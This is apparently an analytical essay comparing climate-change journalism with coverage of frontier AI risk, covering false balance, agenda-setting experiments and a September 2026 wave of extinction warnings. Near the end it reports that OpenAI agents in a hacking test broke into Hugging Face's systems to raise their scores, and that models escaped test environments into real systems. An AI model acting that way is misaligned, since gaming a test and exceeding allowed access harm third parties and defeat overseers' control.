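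This kind of omission is closer to the cooling claim than false balance is. Someone can read an accurate story about a heatwave without learning what climate scientists as a group believe. The equivalent for AI would be an accurate story about a new model that didn't tell readers that researchers disagree about its dangers, or how many are on each side. But Merkley chose issues on which experts agree, so his study cannot show whether reporters describe disagreement any better.

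### Whose press releases reach the newspaper

Rachel Wetts, a sociologist at Brown University, tested organisations' influence on climate news by tracing text from their press releases. Brown University's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020) reports that she classified releases issued between 1985 and 2013 by businesses, campaigners, scientific bodies and public agencies. She then used plagiarism-detection software to find which releases had text that appeared in climate stories in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and USA Today. The study covered 1,768 press releases and 34,948 articles, according to the Climate Social Science Network.

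About 14% of the press releases that opposed climate action or denied the science got coverage, compared with 7% of those that supported action. Business coalitions and trade associations got coverage for 16% of their releases, and other kinds of organisation for 9%. Organisations specialising in science and technology got coverage for 2.9% of theirs.

Opponents of action still did not dominate the news, because they issued only a tenth of the releases. In every 1,000 releases, about 14 of the 100 opposing ones would have got coverage, compared with about 49 of the supporting ones if those numbered 700. Being scarce may even have helped the opponents, since editors like stories about dissent. Wetts herself attributes their higher rate of coverage to journalists' feeling that they must always include an opposing voice.

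The software detects copied wording, so it would miss a story that a reporter wrote after reading a journal article and calling the scientist. Scientific organisations probably reach the news this way more often than trade associations do, which could partly explain the 2.9%.

The finding that business groups have an advantage transfers most easily to AI, because it concerns who gets into the news, not who is right. It fits Gandin's idea of an information subsidy and the counts of company sources in AI news, but none of these shows that a dispute will subside.

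### What made Americans worry

Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change* cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about the climate rose from about 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010. Changes in the physical climate could hardly explain a swing that large.

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of public concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 and compared it with several possible causes. They explained the results for general readers in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012). Statements by party politicians had the largest effect. Concern also rose when the media ran more climate stories, and it fell during the recession and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Major scientific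 reports had a slight effect, and extreme weather had none. Al Gore's 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* strongly raised concern for about a year, until Republican politicians began to question how serious the problem was.

Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, extended the analysis to 2013 and used a method that separates direct causes from indirect ones. Media coverage still had an important influence on concern, but the coverage itself depended largely on what political elites said and the state of the economy. Unlike in the earlier analysis, extreme weather also had an effect. This reversal is a reason for caution about the finer details, since twelve years of quarterly figures give only 48 data points. Both analyses agree that elites influence concern, as does the part of Merkley's thesis that examined 26,000 news stories. He found that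 climate scepticism was strongly associated with how often the news carried cues from party leaders.

These results support one part of the cooling claim by suggesting that the amount of coverage affects public concern, a relationship that researchers have also tested in experiments. They weaken another part because, if politicians largely determine the coverage, newsrooms are passing on a change that began elsewhere. A defender of the claim could reply that newspapers pass it on only because their reporters depend on politicians, and that a newsroom with other sources might have kept covering the subject. The studies cannot test this reply because they treat the media as a single body and never compare newsrooms that use different sources.

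### The fall in coverage since 2021

The Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado keeps the longest count of climate news, following 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries and 14 languages (CU Boulder Today, 2026). According to its *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming*, coverage in 2025 was 14% lower than in 2024 and 38% lower than in 2021, the peak year. 2025 ranked tenth of the 22 years on record.

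Coverage fell again in 2026. In *It reads like satire* (2026), the observatory reported that coverage in the first half of the year was almost 32% below the first half of 2025. The gap for the year so far had narrowed to 25% by August, according to that month's summary, *Windfall war profits* (2026). Western Europe had just had its hottest June and July on record, and the Spanish newspaper El País put the summer's heat deaths in Europe at about 25,000. These events brought August coverage back only to 2% below its level a year earlier.

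American television shows a similar decline. Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, A Quiet Media, A Silenced Majority* (2026) reports that ABC, CBS and NBC cut their climate airtime by 35% in 2025, and that the Washington Post dismantled much of its climate team. Covering Climate Now exists to promote climate journalism and so has an interest in reporting a decline, but the observatory's counts also show one.

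Reporters had plenty of other news to cover, including the Trump administration, the war with Iran and three million pages of files on Jeffrey Epstein, according to the environmental news site Grist. In *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, the British media researcher James Painter says that little newsworthy is coming out in Britain and that the government pays the subject less attention because it has become so contentious. He also warns that the observatory searches for "climate change" and "global warming", so it may miss British stories about the "net zero" emissions target. The counts are also totals rather than shares of all news, and many of these newspapers have shrunk, so climate's share may have fallen by less than 38%.

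Public worry about climate change has not fallen with coverage. A Guardian article that the observatory quotes cites Yale University polling in which about two-thirds of Americans remain worried. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs the Yale programme, says other issues have "leapfrogged" over climate among voters' priorities. He describes a "spiral of climate silence" in which people hear less about the subject and so discuss it less.

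This decline in coverage resembles cooling more than anything else in the climate record. Scientists settled the question of causes, but governments, companies and voters still disagree about fossil fuels, and that disagreement has become less visible. Interest also fell while the planet was getting hotter, so the fall depended little on the evidence. The decline doesn't show how far journalists were responsible. A war is a legitimate reason to run fewer stories about something else, and Painter's explanation again points first to politicians.

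### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Climate scientists agree far more than AI researchers do. McAllister and colleagues cite several studies that put agreement on the human contribution to climate change at 97%. By the contention measure, two climate scientists picked at random have about a 6% chance of disagreeing on it. In late 2023, the AI Impacts project surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On those answers, two respondents picked at random have a 47% to 50% chance of falling on opposite sides of the 10% line.

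The survey is three years old, and most of the people invited did not respond. A threshold also exaggerates disagreement, because a researcher who says 9% and another who says 11% count as opponents. Still, neither side is a fringe, so the climate precedent does not support treating either one the way climate reporters now treat denial. Critics who think the press inflames fear of AI sometimes treat extinction warnings that way, and people who worry about extinction sometimes do the same to those who dismiss it.

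The two figures also differ in kind, because one concerns whether humans are already warming the planet and the other is a forecast of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A closer climate equivalent would be the chance that warming will cause a major ice sheet to collapse by a given date, on which climate scientists disagree a good deal. The best-known climate studies, by Boykoff and Boykoff and by McAllister and colleagues, did not code coverage of such questions, so they leave out the part of climate science that is most like AI risk.

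The companies also behave differently. *No End in Sight*, a review of research on corporate greenwashing, describes firms that argued that emission cuts were infeasible or that climate change would not hurt their region, and others that denied climate change. AI executives, including OpenAI's, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and OpenAI rated its own Astra model a critical hacking risk. A climate reporter who wanted both sides had to call an oil company and a scientist, whereas an AI reporter can get both the warning and the reassurance from one press office. The story then looks balanced even though nobody outside the company has checked it.

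That difference narrows when the argument turns to particular rules. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. McAllister and colleagues note that the climate debate has moved in the same direction, from denying the science to undermining specific policies. AI disputes seem most likely to cool when they are about particular rules, because a company's objections to a clause about audits are harder to put in a headline than its warning about human extinction.

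Climate reporters can also rely on measurements. Each year brings a new global temperature figure, and each heatwave gives editors a reason to return to the subject. AI laboratories and government institutes do measure dangerous abilities, such as how well a model can break into a computer network, but they have no measure of how close the world is to losing control of AI. If events drive coverage, as the summer of 2026 suggests, arguments about frontier AI should fade faster than arguments about the climate did, until something goes visibly wrong.

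Hindsight makes the climate analogy more persuasive than it should be. The warnings of 1988 proved broadly right, so people who warn about AI can cite them to suggest that their own warnings will be too. But an editor in 1988 could not know how the climate warnings would turn out. Twenty years earlier, the biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and famine on that scale did not happen. An editor who gave his forecast the same prominence as the climate warnings would have misjudged it.

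### Fair reporting when experts disagree

If experts are evenly split, giving each side equal space is accurate, but it can still mislead, depending on whom the reporter picks. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, complained of the "dutiful reporting of polarized extreme views". An article on AI that quotes one researcher who is nearly certain of extinction and another who calls it science fiction is balanced, but it leaves out the typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey, who put the chance at about 5%.

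Balance across the media as a whole has a similar weakness. Two channels that lean in opposite directions can average out to balanced coverage even if neither gives its audience a fair account. Landgren, Osborne-Gowey and colleagues (2026), in *US television news coverage of climate change policy*, found the coverage balanced in aggregate but polarised.

Suppose instead that a newspaper covering Lark, the imaginary model that might help an amateur make a virus, asks 30 biosecurity specialists with no financial ties to its maker, Northfield. They answer two questions: would Lark give an untrained person substantial help, and should the company delay the launch? Eighteen say that it would help, eight say that it would not, and four think the evidence is too thin. Twenty-one want a delay. The reporter could then write:

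> Most of the specialists we asked think Lark would help an amateur make a virus, but a sizeable minority disagree. Both groups accept Northfield's finding that volunteers who used Lark did no better than others on the early steps. They disagree about the hardest steps, which the company did not test. Twenty-one of the 30 would delay the launch until someone tests those steps, including three who expect Lark to pass.

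In fewer than 80 words, this shows readers how opinion divides and traces the disagreement to one missing test. It also separates the question of fact from the question of what to do, as Inkstain recommended for climate. A pair of opposing quotations would have hidden that three people who doubt the danger still favour waiting.

The right weight for each view can change. If Northfield runs the missing test and 28 of the 30 specialists then accept that Lark is safe, a story that gives the other two half the space would be false balance. An editor who wants to avoid both failures therefore has to ask the specialists again when there is new evidence.

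Few reporters could do this for a single article, but economics offers an easier method. Since 2012 the University of Chicago's business school has regularly asked a fixed panel of prominent economists whether they agree with statements about policy, and has published each person's answer and confidence. A reporter can look up the result in a few minutes. A panel on frontier AI would be harder to choose, because the people who build the models, the people who study biological weapons and the people who study institutions would answer different parts of the question. Its organisers would have to choose the members before seeing anyone's answers, or each side would accuse them of picking the result.

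## Experiments on whether coverage changes public priorities

In the climate studies, public concern rose when the press ran more stories, but politicians influenced both. Researchers have tried to isolate the press's own effect since 1968. They call this effect agenda-setting, meaning that the amount of coverage influences which issues people treat as important. They began with correlations and later ran experiments, and several teams have run experiments on AI.

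### What the correlations measure

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They asked what concerned the voters most, regardless of what politicians were saying, and what the government should concentrate on. They also coded the campaign coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television newscasts serving the town. In their 1972 paper, they reported a correlation of 0.967 between how much prominent coverage each issue got and how many voters named it.

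That number comes from comparing five categories of issue, such as foreign policy and law and order, so it describes the voters as a group. Suppose 40 voters care only about the war, 30 only about crime and 30 only about taxes, and a newspaper divides its coverage in the same proportions. Its coverage would match the group's priorities perfectly, although no single voter would share them.

Later studies found weaker links. Wanta and Ghanem's 2007 meta-analysis of 90 studies found an average correlation of 0.53, and Luo and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 67 studies found 0.49. A correlation of about 0.5 means that differences in coverage account for roughly a quarter of the differences in public priorities. According to the University of Kansas' *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (2018), the strength of the effect in 16 countries also depended on people's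 age, education and politics, and on the country's wealth and press freedom.

None of these figures shows who influenced whom. If AI rises in both news coverage and public priorities in the same month, editors may have led readers, editors may have followed readers' clicks, or a wave of layoffs may have alarmed everyone at once. Knowing that coverage rose first helps only a little, because editors may have anticipated what readers would want. G. Ray Funkhouser's 1973 study of American news magazines in the 1960s weakened the explanation that events drive both. Coverage and public concern were correlated at 0.78, but coverage of Vietnam, urban riots and campus unrest peaked a year or two before the events did. Editors who were good at guessing their readers' worries could still have produced that pattern.

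The public can also rank an issue high while paying little attention to one aspect of it. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) explain in *Agenda-Setting Research* that the field has widened from studying the prominence of issues to also studying the prominence of their attributes. AI could top the public's list of concerns because of jobs while hardly anyone thinks about losing control of it.

### Altered newscasts and a coin toss

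To test whether coverage changes public priorities or merely follows them, the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder edited the news themselves. For the experiments in *News That Matters* (1987), residents of New Haven, Connecticut, came to an office at Yale every day for a week to watch what they took to be the previous evening's network newscast. The researchers had added stories about weaknesses in America's defences to one group's recordings and kept the subject out of the other's. Viewers rated the importance of eight national problems before and after. Defence rose from sixth place to second in the group that saw the added stories and stayed sixth in the other. In a second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second among viewers shown extra stories about it, but extra stories about inflation made little difference because people already rated it near the top.

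The early experiments had only a few dozen participants each, and participants couldn't change the channel. The measure of importance also mixed together how important people thought a problem was, how much they cared about it, how much more they wanted the government to do and how often they talked about it. Vivid stories about individual victims changed viewers' priorities no more than drier reports did, and sometimes less, which is relevant to complaints about doomsday coverage.

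King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, experimented with real news outlets. They spent almost five years winning the trust of 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the final trials, including The Nation, Ms. and High Country News. For each trial they chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. Two to five outlets then agreed on a subject within that area and wrote roughly one article each.

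The researchers next picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news on the subject and tossed a coin to decide which week the articles would run. The other week was the comparison. The timing of the stories therefore could not have depended on readers' interest or outside events.

King and colleagues ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area, including posts unrelated to the articles. The participating outlets published an average of 10.7 articles in the area during the chosen week and 7.7 during the comparison week. The three extra articles raised the number of posts by 19.4% on the first day, or about 4,400 posts, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth day. Over the week it came to 13,166 posts, which they report as 62.7% of an average day's volume. This was an increase of 10.4% over the whole week. The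 balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' view.

Results varied widely between trials. In the median trial, first-day discussion was only about 5% higher than on the matching day of the comparison week. In the most successful trial it was ten times as high, and in the least successful it was 70% lower. A minority of subjects with large increases therefore account for much of the average.

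### One week of stories about AI risk

Suppose Americans post about frontier AI risk 20,000 times a day in a quiet week. On Tuesday, three small magazines each publish an article about whether people can still follow a model's reasoning. If the average effect applied, about 3,900 extra posts would appear that day and about 12,500 by Sunday, on top of the usual 120,000. Daily posting would by then be back to its usual level. If the effect were closer to the median trial's, the first day would bring only about 1,100 extra posts.

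This is a large effect on public discussion for three articles in small magazines, but probably a tiny effect on public priorities. Even if a different person wrote each extra post, those people would make up about one in 20,000 American adults, too few for an ordinary poll to detect. Many more people would read the posts, but nobody measured the effect on readers. Someone can also post about AI monitoring and still tell a pollster that the country's biggest problem is rent.

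The estimate could be too low because King and colleagues used small outlets. They noticed that a surprise New York Times story about fracking and drinking water coincided with a one-day rise of more than 300% in discussion of water quality. A national newspaper that took up the argument over Astra might have a similar effect.

The estimate could also be too high for frontier AI risks. Immigration and abortion already had organised campaigns and people who regularly argued about them online, whereas far fewer people follow arguments about a model's written reasoning. Most of the outlets leaned left and wrote for readers who already cared about these subjects. Twitter has since become X, with different owners and users. The trials ran only in quiet weeks, and in September 2026 three magazine articles would have competed for attention with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

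### Do extinction headlines distract?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third used American participants, and the second was split between British and American participants. Participants read five headlines with opening lines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of present harms such as bias and misinformation, or as beneficial, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

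The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 7% of the scale's range. Ratings of present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

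These results also give only limited support to the claim that the press inflames fear. Alarming headlines made people slightly more afraid of catastrophe, but participants in the third experiment still considered present harms more likely. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people can discuss distant harms without losing sight of present ones.

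The experiment is less informative about how risks compete for limited space on a front page, money in a research budget or time on a parliamentary committee's calendar, because people rated each risk on its own scale and could give every risk the top score. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether extinction talk diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

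### Concern, priority and support for rules

Support for rules is separate from concern about AI and from the priority people give it, since someone can want compulsory safety tests for a risk they rank low. The claim that routine journalism cools debate is mostly about priority, but experiments on AI have mostly measured concern and support for rules.

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, measuring their support for rules and willingness to act. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of automation and AI, while others read nothing. Those given a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they took in more of it than most newspaper readers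 would.

Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The researchers also invited everyone to sign one of three petitions, and 45% of those who read nothing were willing. The pessimistic statement did not change that figure significantly, and the balanced one lowered it by 3.5 points. Only about 3% of all participants actually signed. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

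The result for the balanced statement complicates the cooling claim. People who read it wanted more government action but were less willing to act themselves. If a fair account of the dispute over frontier risk had the same effect, readers could become better informed and less active at once, and a lack of public pressure would not show that newspapers had hidden the dispute. The comparison is loose, since the statements were about jobs and came from a politician. Battiston and colleagues also suggest a reason for political silence that is unrelated to journalism. The statements moved people's views towards the middle, so parties that want to sharpen their differences have little to gain from the issue.

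A similar gap between concern and support for rules appeared in a May 2024 experiment by researchers at Georgia State University. They gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI, and some also read a mock news article of about 400 words on its benefits or its risks. The risk article made people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and daily life more negative by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The benefits article improved expectations without reducing support for regulation, which is some evidence against the idea that positive coverage reduces public support for rules.

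Support for rules may have little room to rise. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that between 59% and 78% backed oversight, depending on how the question presented it. That 19-point range is larger than the effect of any statement that Battiston and colleagues tested.

Campaigners have also tested which messages work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried several themes on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest and jobs and children the strongest. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see where they would fit into the story. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, but campaigners have good reason to find out whether their most dramatic message fails.

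*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American consultancy Engagious, reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. One sequence worked with conservative and liberal men and women alike. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups have no randomised comparison, so the findings are more a guide to rhetoric than a measure of effect. Still, the sequence treats present and future harms as parts of one argument. Similarly, in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms.

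Changing the messenger seems to matter less. Economists who tested claims about AI's effect on the environment found little difference between claims from a scientist and claims from a journalist. Reporting agreement among scientists may work better. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. Reporters cannot honestly use that method for frontier risk, because researchers disagree too much about it.

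*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk and discussion on AI and extinction. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and agreement that the risk should be a global priority also increased, reaching 96%. But the audience had chosen to attend and started with a high estimate of the risk, and there was no control group. People can also agree that AI risk should be a global priority while saying the same about malaria and nuclear war, so asking them to rank the three would be a better test.

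Experts' views appear harder to change than the public's. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts were randomly assigned to read a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a Wired article that did not mention existential risk. Their views shifted only slightly. Changing the amount of coverage would therefore probably not settle the dispute among experts.

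| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Iyengar and Kinder | Combined score for each national problem | Priority, mixed with concern and demand for action |
| King and colleagues | Number and slant of Twitter posts | Public discussion |
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI's rated capability, and the likelihood and impact of harms | Concern |
| Georgia State University | Expected effects of AI; importance of federal regulation | Concern and support for rules |
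| Battiston and colleagues | Demand for intervention; preferred policies; petitions | Support for rules, and action |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Estimated risk; agreement that it is a global priority | Concern, and priority without a ranking |

Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other social issues, support for AI policies and a petition, but their article focuses on the three ratings in the table. Analysing the other answers would be an easy way to learn more about public priorities.

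### Taking stories away

Almost all these experiments add coverage, whereas the cooling claim is about coverage that never appears. King and colleagues' trials can also be used to estimate the effect of less coverage. In the comparison weeks, the participating outlets published 28% fewer articles on the subject than in the weeks chosen for publication, and Americans wrote about 9% fewer posts. Iyengar and Kinder's control group saw a week of news without defence stories and ranked defence no lower afterwards. A week with less coverage, or none, therefore reduces discussion somewhat and may not change priorities, but nobody has tested the effect over a year.

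The effects fade quickly, which suggests that a subject needs repeated coverage to stay in public discussion. This supports the claim that routine journalism cools debate. But the quick fading also suggests that a burst of alarming coverage has little lasting effect, which weakens the claim that the press inflames fear. Concern can also persist without much messaging. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction, yet 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

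Missing coverage may damage public knowledge more than public opinion. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (2025), Anand, King and colleagues worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, to show more than 15,000 readers altered versions of its front page. Some readers saw a true story that crime had fallen, and others saw a false one that it had risen, which the researchers corrected immediately afterwards. Of those who saw the true story, 68.5% knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. The two groups hardly differed in their sense of safety or their views on facial recognition. The pattern was the same in experiments on unemployment, energy and the gender pay gap.

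These readers saw one story once and answered immediately, and the experiments compared true news with false news rather than with no coverage. If the pattern holds for omissions, readers of a newspaper that leaves out the dispute over monitoring won't know that experts disagree, but their views on regulation will be much the same as anyone else's. The experiments also tested true and false stories in paid advertising space, which changed what readers knew by 23.7 points in the crime experiment, compared with 33.3 for the site's own news. A company may therefore be able to convince the public of its safety claims through advertising, without persuading a reporter.

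In a 2007 paper, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg analysed about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002. The American government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, that took up television time. The Games don't affect how much help disaster victims need, so the lack of coverage probably changed the decision. This is the best evidence that a lack of coverage can affect policy, but officials can send relief quickly without waiting for voters, whereas regulating AI takes years and faces organised opposition.

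A direct test of cooling would combine these methods. For six months, a news site could show half its subscribers its normal coverage and remove stories about the dispute over frontier risk for the other half, then ask everyone to name the country's most important problems. The test would have to be large because few people would name AI. If 4% did so in the first group and 3% in the second, the researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The site's editor would also have to agree to hide news from paying readers for half a year, whereas the outlets in King and colleagues' experiment only had to let a coin toss choose the week of publication.

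## The extinction warnings of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, ordinary news programmes showed Americans far more about human extinction than volunteers have seen in any experiment. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, and within six days the heads of the leading AI companies had called for slower development and President Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax. The episode is a problem for the claim that routine journalism cools debate, because newsrooms following their usual habits led with the dispute. It is also the best recent example for the view that the press inflames fear.

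### From the resignation to the president's posts

Company leaders had already begun to sound alarmed. On Sunday 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing to build self-improving models was risky and that he favoured binding rules as well as voluntary restraint. But two days later OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026).

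Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X that same Tuesday, 8 September. Nolan dates the post to Monday, but Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* both say Tuesday. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, a newsletter dated Wednesday, says "yesterday evening". X encodes the posting time in each post's ID, and the ID in the link in Bode's *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) corresponds to a few minutes past eight on Tuesday evening in New York.

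Coxon was 27 and had helped train AI models for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his account, OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported him almost at once. Evan Hubinger gave his odds of extinction and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) once models far surpass humans. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Hopkins reports that The Wall Street Journal had a story within hours.

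By Wednesday afternoon politicians in both parties had joined in. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column on the "AI twilight zone" quotes the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, who accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". It also quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses beating China but called the risks "dangerous and frightening". On Thursday the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed Coxon's message as a "doom loop". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports his remarks alongside support for the warning from Paul Christiano, a former government AI safety official who was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction.

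The company heads spoke on Saturday 12 September (times from Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI progress. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls of this kind, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed at 7 p.m.

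Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asks companies to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. It then asks companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and asks those countries' governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. It does not ask companies to stop training models.

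In Ireland on Sunday, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI a negative force. On Monday 14 September he published a string of posts on his network, Truth Social. He compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and Vice-President Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, backed him (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). The same day he phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles during an interview with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

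NBC's morning programme Today had opened that day with "Doomsday warning!", according to Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026). ABC and NBC also led their evening bulletins with the story, as Bonilla (2026) complains in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*. Fox News dates the ABC bulletin it quotes to 15 September, but the bulletin probably aired on Monday, because it presents the president's posts as fresh news and Bonilla was already writing about ABC's opening at 1 a.m. on Tuesday.

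### Why this warning spread

Other people had given much the same warning before, and most were better known than Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier warnings, some of which have figures for their reach.

| Date | Warning | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, resigns from OpenAI | 6.1 million views |
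| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | Staff at several AI companies ask the American government to help slow automated AI development | More than 1,100 signatures |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | More than 100 million views within days |

These figures are rough. X counts a view each time a post appears on somebody's screen. Huamani's statement that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight therefore overstates what the counter measures. Still, no plausible counting error would close a gap of sixteen to one with Leike or a hundred to one with Sharma.

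Lichtenberg points first to Coxon's colleagues. Hubinger, Marks and a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, still worked at Anthropic when they said that Coxon was broadly right. This probably mattered a lot to reporters, who can easily treat one departing employee as disgruntled. The posts were an unusually complete information subsidy, because a reporter could quote both Coxon and Anthropic's head of alignment research, who agreed with him, on the record without making a phone call.

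His next explanation is that the public was already angry about AI for other reasons. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, data centres were not a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, from opposing parties, had moved to restrict construction. This explains the gap with 2023 and 2024 better than the gap with February 2026, when three trackers showed opinion on data centres turning against the industry. Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" came that month and reached about a million views.

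Chance may account for some of the rest. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade," in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. A cascade can start because a few large accounts happened to share a post early. It can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or wrong.

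Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, gives a simpler explanation in Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). She says such warnings always get huge coverage because they tap into primal fears. But Sharma appealed to the same fears and got a hundredth of the attention. One case isn't enough to separate the remaining explanations, because the support from colleagues, the anger about data centres and the events of the summer all came in the same few months.

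### What the July breaches contributed

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to score higher. OpenAI and Anthropic announced within about a week of each other that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

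The breaches came up at nearly every stage of the September episode. Marks cited them in his thread supporting Coxon. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI case, Ball writes. Josh Tyrangiel of the Atlantic described it on Today when the presenter asked how worried viewers should be. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that models were breaking out of their labs. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about pace: the OpenAI case, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up work on its successors.

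On their own, though, the breaches had not set off anything comparable. The staff letter came days or weeks after OpenAI's breach and grew to about 1,400 signatories, but Lichtenberg counts it among the warnings that failed to break through. The most likely explanation is that the breaches made the later warning easier to believe and to illustrate. Reporters writing about extinction usually have nothing to show their audience, but in September they had a named victim and a company that admitted what its software had done.

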